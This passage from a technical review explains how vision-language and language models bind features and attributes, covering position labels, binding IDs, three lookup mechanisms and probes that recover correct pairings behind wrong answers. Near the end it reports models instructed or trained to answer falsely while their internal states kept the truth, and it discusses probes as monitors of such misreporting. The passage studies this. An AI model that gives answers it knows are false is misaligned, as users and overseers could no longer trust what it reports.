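- With two objects, a red L and a green T add one L and one green thing, for a total of two. If a green L replaces either of them, the total is three.
- With four objects, each distractor again adds one, so the total is four without the target and five with it.
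- With 50 objects, the totals are 50 and 51.

If the system has the number of objects but its estimates of totals are off by about 10%, it will usually detect the target among four objects and almost never among 50. In the easy search, there is either one green object or none, however many red circles there are, so adding circles doesn't make the search harder.

Two scenes with four objects each show why triplets matter. The first has a red square, a blue circle, a green star and a yellow cross. The second has a red square, a red circle, a blue circle and a green star. In the first scene, red is linked only to the square. In the second, red is linked to the square and a circle, and circles are linked to red and blue. A system that follows these links can go from square to red to circle to blue, and report a blue square that isn't there.

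If models stored no links between colours and shapes, they would do worse on the first scene, because its four colours and four shapes can be paired in 24 ways and those in the second scene in only seven. They actually do worse when objects share features, as in the second scene, which suggests that they store links but sometimes follow the wrong one.

### Position as a label

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) looked for such links inside Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model. They showed the model a grid of objects and had it complete a caption that described all but one of them. In the middle layers, the residual stream at the end of the caption held the position of the undescribed object. It held the object's colour and shape only in later layers. The model seems to find the object's position first and then use it as a label for looking up the object's features,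 much as text-only models appear to use labels of their own.

To test this, they asked the model for the colour of one shape among four and exchanged the position labels of two objects inside it. The exchange was 93 to 99% effective in making the model give the other object's colour. Assouel and colleagues then compared grids with more and less sharing of features. With nine objects, one kind of grid used only three colours and three shapes, while the other gave every object its own. With 16 objects, some sharing remained in both kinds, which used four and nine colours and shapes respectively. More sharing made the labels weaker and the answers less accurate. In a further test on the grids with more sharing, they replaced the weak label with the average label for the same position in the grids with less:

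| Objects in grid | Less sharing | More sharing | More sharing, label replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 16 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which is good evidence that weak labels cause many of the errors. The remaining errors may have another cause, or the average label may be too crude to correct them. Assouel and colleagues could not say why shared features weaken the labels. They compare the labels to Pylyshyn's visual indexes, but a visual index is supposed to stay with an object as it moves, while these labels belong to places in a still image.

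Other studies support the idea that shared codes are involved. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for colours and for coloured shapes from three open models. The more two vectors overlapped, the more errors the models made in visual search. This is only a correlation, but the vectors do affect what a model reports. When the researchers replaced the vector for red with the one for blue, Qwen2.5-VL described a red rose as blue.

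Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that the same model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. They then trained two versions of the model to search scenes of 50 coloured letters with at most one target. One version learned to answer at once, and the other learned to write down each letter's coordinates, colour and shape in turn until it found the target. Both were almost perfect on scenes like those in training, but only the second worked well on scenes with several targets, which should have been easier. In a similar experiment on counting, the accuracy of the version that answered at once fell to 0% when there were more objects than in training.

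In 2024, Campbell and colleagues predicted that if training on crowded scenes eliminated the errors, it would do so by replacing compositional codes with special ones, and the model would then generalise poorly. The result is consistent with that prediction, but Haputhanthri and colleagues counted correct answers rather than swaps, so better binding may not explain all of the improvement.

### Do similar errors have the same cause?

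In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) had 1,250 people and three small Google models search for a solid yellow square or cube among up to 256 objects. Across 18 kinds of display, the error rates of people and models had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation alone cannot show whether people and models share a mechanism. The researchers raise the possibility that some displays, such as crowded images full of similar objects, might be difficult for any observer.

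Defenders of the interference account can reply that it predicts which displays will cause errors, even when the number of objects stays the same. The triplets, the split images and the repaired labels all support this. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues is a harder test, because people and models showed opposite effects. In one condition, the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares. In another, blue circles replaced some of each. The second condition was harder for the models but easier for people, probably because people ignored everything blue and had fewer yellow objects to check.

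The account can explain this if triplets are what matters. The blue circles share a colour with the blue squares and a shape with the yellow circles, and the object missing from such a triplet is a yellow square. The models did tend to report a yellow square when there was none. But if the number of distractors resembling the target matters instead, the account predicts the opposite, because a blue circle shares neither colour nor shape with a yellow square. Its predictions are therefore less definite than the reply suggests.

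Results from another condition are harder to explain by interference. The distractors were blue squares, yellow circles and textured yellow squares, so all the features of a solid yellow square were present, and interference should again have led the models to report targets that were not there. Instead, in the three-dimensional version, they missed up to 79% of real targets and almost never reported a false one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on a default answer when a scene is too complex, which would be a fault in how they decide rather than in how they bind features.

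Stronger models no longer fail the basic test. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, had models look for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right half the time, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time. As a substitute for reaction time, Wick counted the reasoning tokens each model wrote before answering. GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens for each added letter when the target was present and three more when it was absent. People instead slow down more when the target is absent, by about 26 milliseconds per item compared with 9 when it is present, because they have to check more of the display before they can rule the target out.

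Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens, so it did not visibly go through the letters one by one. This counts against the claim that a system with shared codes must process objects one at a time. The model may have learned separate codes for simple combinations such as a red T, or its limit may be higher than 32 letters. Its one clear failure was on a display that needed no binding. When asked whether there was a tilted bar among vertical bars, it was right in only 51 of 100 trials.

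### Shell games

Moving objects are a different problem, because a label based on position goes out of date when the object moves. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, made 12-second videos in which a ball disappears under one of three identical cups, or a card is turned face down among three, and pairs of objects then swap places five times. Every model they tested without special training, including Gemini-3-Pro, scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Most could find the ball when nothing moved, but did much worse after a single swap.

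An older set of real cup videos had hidden this weakness because models could use the cups' appearance in some of them. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set, but about 36% once Liu and Lee removed videos in which the cups were transparent or looked different from each other. In the cartoon-animal experiments, people also tracked better when they could recognise a lost target by its appearance.

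Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects through videos of any length belongs to a class of problems that, if a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve without writing down intermediate steps. This result does not explain the low scores, because the models failed even with two or three cups. Some of the failures were also not binding errors. Gemini-3-Pro wrote out a coherent list of exchanges, but some of them had never happened, so it would have lost track of the ball even if it had perfectly remembered where it had placed the ball.

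By October 2026, the best models could play the game. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 94% on the cup videos and 96% on the card videos, and GPT-6.1 scored 100% on both. On the real cup videos that Liu and Lee had filtered, GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. Open models still did no better than guessing. But the game has only one target, so these scores don't show whether GPT-6.1 could follow four named targets, as people try to do in identity tracking.

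Yang and colleagues also tested the models with a separate program that numbered each cup and tracked it through the shuffle. The model only had to say which number the ball was under just after the ball disappeared, then answer from a written record of where that cup ended up. With this help, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 28% to 100% on the artificial cup videos and from 34% to 51% on the real ones. When the researchers showed it the artificial videos again alongside the record, it fell to 38% because it relied on its own reading of the shuffle instead of the correct record. GPT-6.1 dropped from 92.5% to 71% with the program on the real videos, where its own tracking was more reliable than the program's.

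## How a language model looks up which attribute belongs to whom

A model that reads a list of names and permissions needs some label to tie each name to its permission. The image models that Assouel and colleagues examined used an object's position in the picture as that label. Text models use similar labels, which work well for short lists but become unreliable in the middle of long ones.

### Matching tags

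Feng and Steinhardt gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds a pair of matching vectors, called *binding IDs*, to its representations of Alice and France, and a different pair to its representations of Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose binding ID matches his.

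In the running example, the vector at Ana's name would be "Ana" plus tag 1, and the vector at her permission would be "payroll" plus tag 1. The pairings are preserved because the model keeps a separate vector for each token, instead of adding the vectors into a single total as in the earlier example.

The interchange intervention described earlier replaces both the attribute and its tag at a token. To show that the tag determines the pairing, Feng and Steinhardt had to change the tag alone. They averaged the vectors at the first country and at the second country across 500 sample texts, then subtracted the first average from the second. The countries differ from text to text, so they cancel out and leave the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference at France and subtracting it at Thailand swaps the tags but leaves the countries in place.

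If the tags determine the pairing, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In LLaMA-30b, accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the tags on the two people had the same effect. When the researchers swapped both sets of tags, each person matched the original country again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size made almost no difference. These results are strong evidence that the tags control the answer.

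The tags also work across different kinds of text. In texts about three people, where guessing is right 33% of the time, the model scored 88% with tags taken from similar texts, 80% with tags from texts about fruit, and 47% with tags from biographies. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two tags close together, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the same as guessing between two people. A model whose tags lie too close together could therefore swap two people's countries while still storing every name and country.

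### Order of mention

Dai and colleagues investigated what the tags encode. They gave Llama 2 7B lists of seven objects in lettered boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors at the box letters in the questions. In the middle layers, these vectors lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned the boxes.

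Next, the researchers produced swaps by changing a single quantity inside the model, the position of Box Z's vector along this direction. After one step, the model answered that Box Z contained the stone, and after two steps, the map. Further steps produced later objects, although the model sometimes repeated or skipped one because each place in the order covers a range of values.

Order of mention is different from position in the text. A filler phrase at the start of the prompt shifts every later token but leaves the order of the boxes unchanged. The values along Dai and colleagues' direction closely followed the order and had almost no correlation with the length of the filler. This fits another of Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, in which changing the model's positional information so that two names appeared to trade places had little effect on the answers. The model had apparently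 already worked out the order as it read and stored it in the vectors.

The boxes and objects also lined up in order when the text mentioned them without saying that any object was in any box, so the direction mainly records order rather than whether two things belong together. Order is enough for a simple list, where the third name goes with the third permission. But people usually have several attributes, such as a permission and a deadline. For such cases, *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes a grid in which each cell combines an entity's number with a relation's number.

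### Three ways to find the answer

Much of the early evidence came from lists of only two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20. They call each clause, such as "Ann loves pie", an entity group, and they distinguish three ways in which a model could find out what Ann loves:

- With the *positional mechanism*, the model stores the group's place in the list, such as "second", and retrieves the food from that place.
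- With the *lexical mechanism*, it stores the name "Ann" and retrieves the food from the group that contains Ann.
- With the *reflexive mechanism*, it stores a pointer to the word "pie" and follows it to that word in the text.

All three normally give the same answer, so the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the three answers would differ. In the Tim prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the Ann prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

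They ran the model on the Ann prompt and copied the residual stream at the last token, in the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. They then put this vector in the same place in a run on the Tim prompt. The model's answer shows which kind of information it used:

| Mechanism | Information copied from the Ann prompt | Answer in the Tim prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second group | jam |
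| Lexical | the name Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the copy has no effect) | | tea |

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) calls the lexical mechanism perhaps the most intuitive and "correct" of the three. The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question, whereas the positional mechanism first converts the name into a place in the list.

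### Why a model needs a pointer

The reflexive mechanism looks circular, since the model seems to need the answer to find it, but it is necessary because attention in these models can only draw on earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so the vector at "tea" can include the name. When asked what Tim loves, the model can look for a vector that includes "Tim" and find the correct answer at "tea".

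If the question is who loves tea, the model needs to find "Tim". But it processed "Tim" before it reached "tea", so the vector at "Tim" cannot include the drink, and searching for "tea" will not find it. The model can instead use a pointer, in these steps:

1. At "tea" in the list, the model copies a pointer to "Tim".
2. At "tea" in the question, it copies the pointer from the earlier "tea".
3. At the last token, it receives the pointer and follows it back to "Tim".

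If a list gives each name before its permission, an assistant would rely more on the lexical mechanism to answer "What may Dev do?" and more on the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who may delete records?"

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this explanation in Gemma 2 2B by blocking attention between particular tokens. For questions like "Who loves tea?", they blocked attention from "tea" in the question to the earlier "tea" and the token after it, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came later in its group, the model was still right 90% of the time, even with attention blocked from the question's word to every name and attribute in the list. This fits the explanation, because the lexical mechanism needs only the name in the question.

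The copied vector might also have contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, the researchers used a food in the Ann prompt, such as cod, that did not appear in the Tim prompt. When they copied the vector from the usual layer, the model did not answer "cod", which is what one would expect if the vector pointed to a missing word. When they copied it from the next layer, after retrieval had begun, the model did answer "cod", so it was able to name a food that was missing from the text.

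### Adding up the scores

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in one equation. It gives a score to the answer in each group *i*:

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex × [i = l] + w_ref × [i = r]

Here *p* is the place the positional mechanism looks up, *l* is the group containing the name in the question, and *r* is the group the pointer leads to. N is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on *p* with standard deviation σ. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms therefore each contribute to only one group, whereas the positional mechanism also contributes to neighbouring groups.

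The weights *w* set how much each mechanism counts, and the weights for the spikes can vary with position in the list. The width of the bell curve also varies, following σ = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ, where *n* is the number of groups. The researchers estimated the weights and α, β and γ from the model's behaviour. The fitted curve is narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end. Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum turns the scores into probabilities.

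Suppose an assistant serves seven people, listed in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev, Farid, Grace and Hugo, each with a different permission. Someone asks what Dev may do, so *p*, *l* and *r* are all 4. This example uses invented weights of 10 for the bell curve, 2 for the lexical spike and 1 for the reflexive spike.

With a narrow bell curve (σ = 0.5), Dev's permission gets 8.0 points from position alone, Chloe's and Farid's get 1.1 each, and the others get almost nothing. The assistant would give Dev's permission with a probability of 99.7%, even without the spikes. With a wide curve (σ = 2), the scores are much closer together:

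| Whose permission | Points from the wide curve | Probability, curve only | Probability, curve and spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 1.99 | 25% | 87% |
| Chloe or Farid (each) | 1.76 | 20% | 3% |
| Ben or Grace (each) | 1.21 | 11% | 2% |
| Ana or Hugo (each) | 0.65 | 6% | 1% |

With the wide curve alone, the assistant would be more likely to name the permission of one of Dev's two neighbours (39%) than Dev's own (25%). The spikes prevent most of these swaps by adding three points to Dev's permission. If they added only 1.5, the probability of the right answer would fall to 60%, with a 21% chance of a swap with a neighbour.

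Dev's permission has the highest score even in the worst of these cases, so an assistant that always chose the highest-scoring answer would be right. But the equation describes averages over many prompts. In individual runs with a copied vector, the models often chose a group near the place the positional mechanism looked up, so the highest score can fall on a neighbouring group.

### What the models did with 20 groups

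The nine models had between 2 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine did two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians, their genres and their instruments. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B also did eight more, on subjects such as laboratory experiments and sports.

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism largely determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the answers in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. Many other answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions but clustered around the place that the positional mechanism looked up, which is why the equation has a bell curve. The pattern was similar in all nine models.

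The researchers deliberately made the three mechanisms conflict, so the 20% is not an accuracy score. In ordinary prompts, all three lead to the same group. In the experiments on blocked attention, Gemma 2 2B was right 98% of the time without intervention. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms can therefore make up for an imprecise positional one, at least in lists like these.

To test the equation, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried every combination of the three places in a list of 20, which gives 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and averaged 150 interventions for each. They fitted the equation to 70% of the results and tested it on 15% that they had kept apart. They measured the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task, where each group had three items:

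| What the prediction uses | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position only, one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Position only, bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive spikes only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The results show that the model's information about position is imprecise but useful, and that the other two mechanisms add precision. The researchers mainly compare the full equation, which averages 0.95, with position alone, which averages 0.44. But the 0.44 comes from a version that puts all the probability on one exact place, and it is lower than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. Position alone does much better with a bell curve.

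Qwen 2.5 7B depended more on position. On the same task, the full equation scored 0.92 to 0.94, while one exact place scored 0.53 to 0.56.

### More pairs or more text

A longer list has more text as well as more groups of names and attributes, and either could make the positional mechanism less precise. To separate the two, Gur-Arieh and colleagues took lists of 3 to 19 groups and added sentences without names or attributes until each prompt was as long as one with 20 groups. The results stayed close to those for the same number of groups without padding, rather than matching those for 20 groups. In this range, the number of groups therefore mattered more than the length of the text. But even 20 short clauses make a brief text, so this test is only weak evidence about long documents.

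To test longer texts, the researchers put filler sentences between the groups in the box task and ran it on Gemma 2 2B. Making the text up to ten times as long hardly changed the mix of mechanisms. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the positional one gained some, though it also became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, there was almost no usable information about position in the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. That is plausible, but the experiment measured which mechanism the model used rather than how often it was right.

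Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured accuracy with prompts that listed names with tasks, gave a block of filler, and then asked for one person's task. With eight pairs, the median accuracy of eight models fell from 54% without filler to 20% with 256 tokens of it. Binding errors explain only part of this drop, because the same amount of filler reduced accuracy by a median of about 14% when the prompt listed only one person and task, which left no other task to give by mistake.

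So a small amount of filler can do harm, even though it hardly changed the mix of mechanisms in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Ravulapalli and Chadha put all their filler between the list and the question, and many of their models were older or smaller.

They also estimated how many pairs a model can handle before its accuracy falls to halfway between its score with one pair and the level of guessing. Among 11 models of up to 3 billion parameters, this number grew as model size to the power 0.82. At that rate, a model ten times as large could handle about 6.6 times as many pairs. Size was not the only factor. In a broader but less precise comparison, Pythia models stayed between three and six pairs from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, while Qwen 2.5 3B reached the test's maximum of 24.

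The wrong answers in Ravulapalli and Chadha's study also test the bell curve, which predicts that swaps tend to involve neighbours. A pair's place in the list helped predict whether the model would make a mistake, but the wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than chance. Accuracy was best for early pairs and did not recover at the end of the list, possibly because of the filler before the question. The study tested position alone, so it does not refute the full equation. The evidence for swaps between neighbours comes mainly from runs in which researchers altered the model's vectors, and the ordinary mistakes in this study do not support that prediction.

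### Newer designs and similar names

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on how a model is built. Most transformers give attention some information about how far apart tokens are. Many older designs do this the same way in every layer. Many newer ones vary it from layer to layer, and some leave it out of the layers that can attend to the whole text.

*Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the copying experiment with 20 groups on 22 open models. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 models that treated every layer alike. In each of the nine models with newer designs, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen 2.5 72B to 22% in Gemma 4 2B.

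These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. A probe could read a group's place in the list with 95% accuracy in a model that had positional information in every layer, but with only 83% accuracy in one that had it just in the layers that draw on nearby text. A probe for the object in each group was about 99% accurate in both models. The change in design had weakened the model's record of order without affecting its record of the objects.

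A model that depends less on order should have more trouble with similar names. To test this, the researchers hid four codes in a long text, each made of four words and paired with a number, and asked for the number that went with one of them. When the codes had no words in common, the model with positional information in every layer was right 97% of the time and the newer model 88%. When the codes shared two words, the scores were 85% and 57%. The newer model did better when it had to report several numbers rather than choose between them. For example, when one code had several numbers and the model had to report them all, it scored 81% against 35%.

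In a version of the test with longer texts, between 82% and 94% of the newer design's wrong answers were numbers that belonged to other codes, which makes them swaps by the definition used here. But the model may have stored every pairing correctly and confused the code in the question with a similar one. McMaster and colleagues argue that people make swaps for a similar reason, because they remember the cue imprecisely. An assistant might make the same mistake with two accounts whose names differ by one word. More distinct account names would then help, even if the model's memory for the pairings stayed the same.

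### From simple lists to ordinary text

Gur-Arieh and colleagues built their prompts from templates. When they varied the wording of each clause, using 12 phrasings for each of two tasks, the results for two models stayed the same. But every clause stated one set of pairings, and no name or attribute appeared in more than one group. In a real workplace, Ana and Ben might both be allowed to deploy code, so "Who may deploy?" would have two correct answers. The pairings also stayed fixed throughout each prompt, whereas *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) studies pairings that change. The method also requires access to a model's internal vectors, so outside researchers can use it only on open models.

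Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, show that even a short, clear sentence can be hard for a language model. They wrote sentences in which two people share one object, for example that Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. A second sentence reversed the roles for drinks. The model then had to complete a statement about what one of them prepares or consumes. To do this, it has to link "food" to Alice as the preparer and to Bob as the consumer.

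Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on these shared-object sentences, and several larger open models often got them wrong. Most models were almost perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts, so they could handle the number of pairings. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also mostly succeeded on the shared-object sentences, but how is unknown. Even a score of 75% would not show success, because a model could reach it by storing one of the two links for each object and guessing the other.

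Bogdan and Lindsey also found that Qwen3-32B keeps some information that it does not use for such questions. In a list of characters, a probe could read both a character's own trait and the previous character's trait from that character's vectors. Changing this second copy of the previous trait did not change the model's answer about which character was tall, but changing the vectors at the characters' own descriptions did. The tests required an immediate answer. A model that can first write out its reasoning will often restate a sentence with a shared object as two sentences, each with a single pairing.

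## Wrong answers when the right pairing is still inside the model

Suppose the assistant reads the list of permissions, then a long unrelated message, and then answers that Dev may deploy code, when Dev's listed permission is to delete records. Two faults could cause this error. The vector from which the model answers may contain nothing that links Dev to deleting records, or it may contain the link but another permission gets a higher score. In the first case, the model needs the information again. In the second, someone who can read the model's vectors might notice the error, or even correct it, without knowing the right answer.

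In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari tried to find out how often the second fault occurs. They call such errors "legible failures".

### Reading the pairing on wrong trials

The researchers reused the lists described earlier, in which each of eight nouns has an action word as its task. They followed each list with 64 random tokens and then a question about one noun's task. They counted the model's answer as whichever of the 25 possible action words it scored highest. They also trained a probe to predict the right word from the residual stream at the last token of the question. They then counted how often the probe was right on the trials the model got wrong.

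Trying a probe on each of a model's dozens of layers and reporting the best score would partly reward luck, so the researchers split each run's 600 trials into three groups of 200. They trained the probes on the first group and used the second to choose a layer. They then retrained that layer's probe on both groups and measured its accuracy on the unused third group.

The baseline is 12.5%, the score a probe would get by guessing among the eight words in the list. If the model's wrong answer is one of the eight, a slightly stricter baseline would be 14%, the score a probe would get by ruling out that answer and guessing among the other seven.

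The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, and 14 of them made enough errors to analyse. The probe was right on an average of 32% of those errors, 19.6 percentage points above the baseline (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6), and the median across models was 29%. Some of the correct answers must have been due to chance. If the probe either reads the pairing or guesses among the eight words, 32% corresponds to reading it in about 22% of the errors.

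The probe was right on 65% of OPT-1.3B's errors but did no better than guessing on those of the two smallest models. It tended to do better on more accurate models' errors. Strong models may therefore usually still contain the right pairing when they answer wrongly, but the two most accurate models made too few errors to check. Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of questions correctly, leaving about four errors in 200 trials. The models behind the main result answered between 11% and 69% of the questions correctly.

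### Checking what the probe reads

A probe might beat the baseline with a shortcut, such as favouring the last word in the list. To test for this, the researchers kept each list the same and asked about all eight nouns. A probe that ignored the noun in the question would give the same answer eight times and be right once. The actual probes were right about half the time on average and beat the baseline in 15 of the 16 models.

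This control includes trials that the model answered correctly, so it doesn't fully rule out that the probes used shortcuts on the trials it got wrong. If a model mostly fails on nouns late in the list, a probe that favours late words will do well on those trials. Shortcuts are unlikely to explain the highest scores, because those probes followed the question closely, but they could matter for the weaker models.

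The researchers repeated the main test on eight more models, using separately written code, four pairs and no filler. The probe was right on 47 to 80% of the errors, against a baseline of 25%.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported a similar result in Qwen2.5-3B. When the model gave the wrong value after 256 tokens of filler, a probe identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with 39% after 512 tokens. The paper compares both figures with a 2% chance of guessing right among about 50 candidates. But the prompts gave values to only two keys, so a guess between those two values would be right about half the time. Against that 50% baseline, only the 74% result is good evidence that the model still had the right pairing.

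### Errors that researchers caused on purpose

A model can also give a wrong answer because someone has made it do so. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tested whether the pairings survive inside a 13-billion-parameter model in that case. Their *propositional probes* turn the model's vectors into a list of facts, such as "Greg, nurse", in three steps:

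1. Simple probes find the tokens that hold a name, a country, a food or an occupation.
2. A similarity measure compares the binding ID at each attribute with the binding ID at each name.
3. Each attribute goes to the name with the best match.

To build the similarity measure, Feng and colleagues had to find the part of the vectors that holds the binding IDs. They moved two people's IDs together so that the model could do no better than chance, then calculated which small, matching changes to a name and an attribute would restore the right answer. Fifty of the vector's 5,120 dimensions were enough to swap pairings.

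Each test text gave a country, a food and an occupation for each of two people, six facts in total. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number of distinct facts across the two lists. A list with five right facts and one wrong one scores 5/7, or 0.71. The table compares the probes with asking the model directly, both normally and with an added instruction to always answer the opposite.

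| Text | Asking, normal | Probes, normal | Asking, "opposite" | Probes, "opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The instruction roughly halved the scores of the model's answers about English texts but hardly affected the probes' scores. When Feng and colleagues instead trained the model to give false answers about Spanish texts, its answers scored 0 and the probes scored 0.68.

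These results show that a model can hold the right pairing while giving a wrong answer, which matters for an assistant that reads a malicious email. They don't show that accidental swaps arise in this way, because the prompt told the model to answer falsely. Another of their tests is closer to an accidental swap, because nobody told the model to misreport. The texts gave the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes against stereotype. Both the model's answers and the probes were biased towards the stereotype, but the probes much less so. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when the model forms the pairing, and some when it answers.

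The method is not yet ready to monitor a shared assistant. With three people in the text, the similarity measure did not clearly separate the second from the third. Even with two people, the probes got all six facts right in 55% of the English stories, while asking the model normally got them all right in 93%.

### What a readable pairing doesn't prove

A model can answer wrongly while its output scores still contain the right pairing, so a probe that reads the right pairing on an error does not show that the model lost the information on the way to its answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. In terms of the running example, suppose a model always gives "payroll" a score of 0, and gives "deployment" −2 when payroll is right and −1 when deployment is right. Payroll always has the higher score, so the model always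 answers "payroll". On every error, a probe could read "deployment" from the model's vector, but anyone could also work out the right answer from the score for deployment.

To test whether this happens in practice, they trained one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final vector and another on its scores for the 25 candidate words. On 193 errors with new wording, the first decoder was right 14% of the time and the second 18%, and a finer measure showed no reliable difference between them. Guessing at random among the six words in the list would be right 17% of the time, so neither decoder recovered much information and the test can't answer the question.

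In 43 of those errors, the right word had the second-highest score. That fits the account by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, in which the model adds up scores from several lookup mechanisms, so the right answer can score high and still rank below a wrong one.

### Disagreement as a warning

A probe that often reads the right pairing when the model answers wrongly could also help detect wrong answers. Its confidence alone is a poor guide, because it can read the right word with high confidence while the model gives another. *Legible Failures* therefore makes the confidence score positive when the probe and the model agree and negative when they disagree. If the probe reads "payroll" with 90% confidence, the score is +0.9 when the model answers "payroll" and −0.9 when it answers "deployment".

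The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The signed score's AUROC was on average 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest scores. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was only 0.003 better than the model's. The signed score kept its advantage in six models when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the filler or the number of pairs without retraining the probe.

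But the signed score was not clearly better than entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the candidate answers. The difference was 0.025, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.078. Entropy needs no probe, so it is probably the more practical warning unless someone also wants to know what the right answer might be.

Research on other kinds of error also suggests that a model's output already contains most of the useful information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal vectors to signals from the output improved AUROC by 0.002 to 0.060. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tried to read correct answers to general-knowledge questions from the vectors of 12 models. This always worked less well than the best output-based method on three benchmarks, and worked better only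 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

### Pushing the answer towards the decoded pairing

The probe's reading can also serve as a target for repair. The method in *Legible Failures* changes the vector *h* at the last token of the question:

new h = h + 0.5 × ‖h‖ × u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector and *u* is a unit vector, so the push is half as long as the vector. To find *u*, the researchers averaged the vectors from training trials for each action word, then took the direction from the average for the word the model is about to give to the average for the word the probe reads. The method does not use the correct answer, and it leaves the vector unchanged if the probe and the model agree.

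The researchers tested this on a different version of the task, with six pairs and 256 tokens of code-like filler. The last column of the table shows the results of pushing towards the correct word instead of the probe's word.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired | Correct answers kept | Errors repaired, correct target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 93% | 94% |
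| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 94% | 100% |

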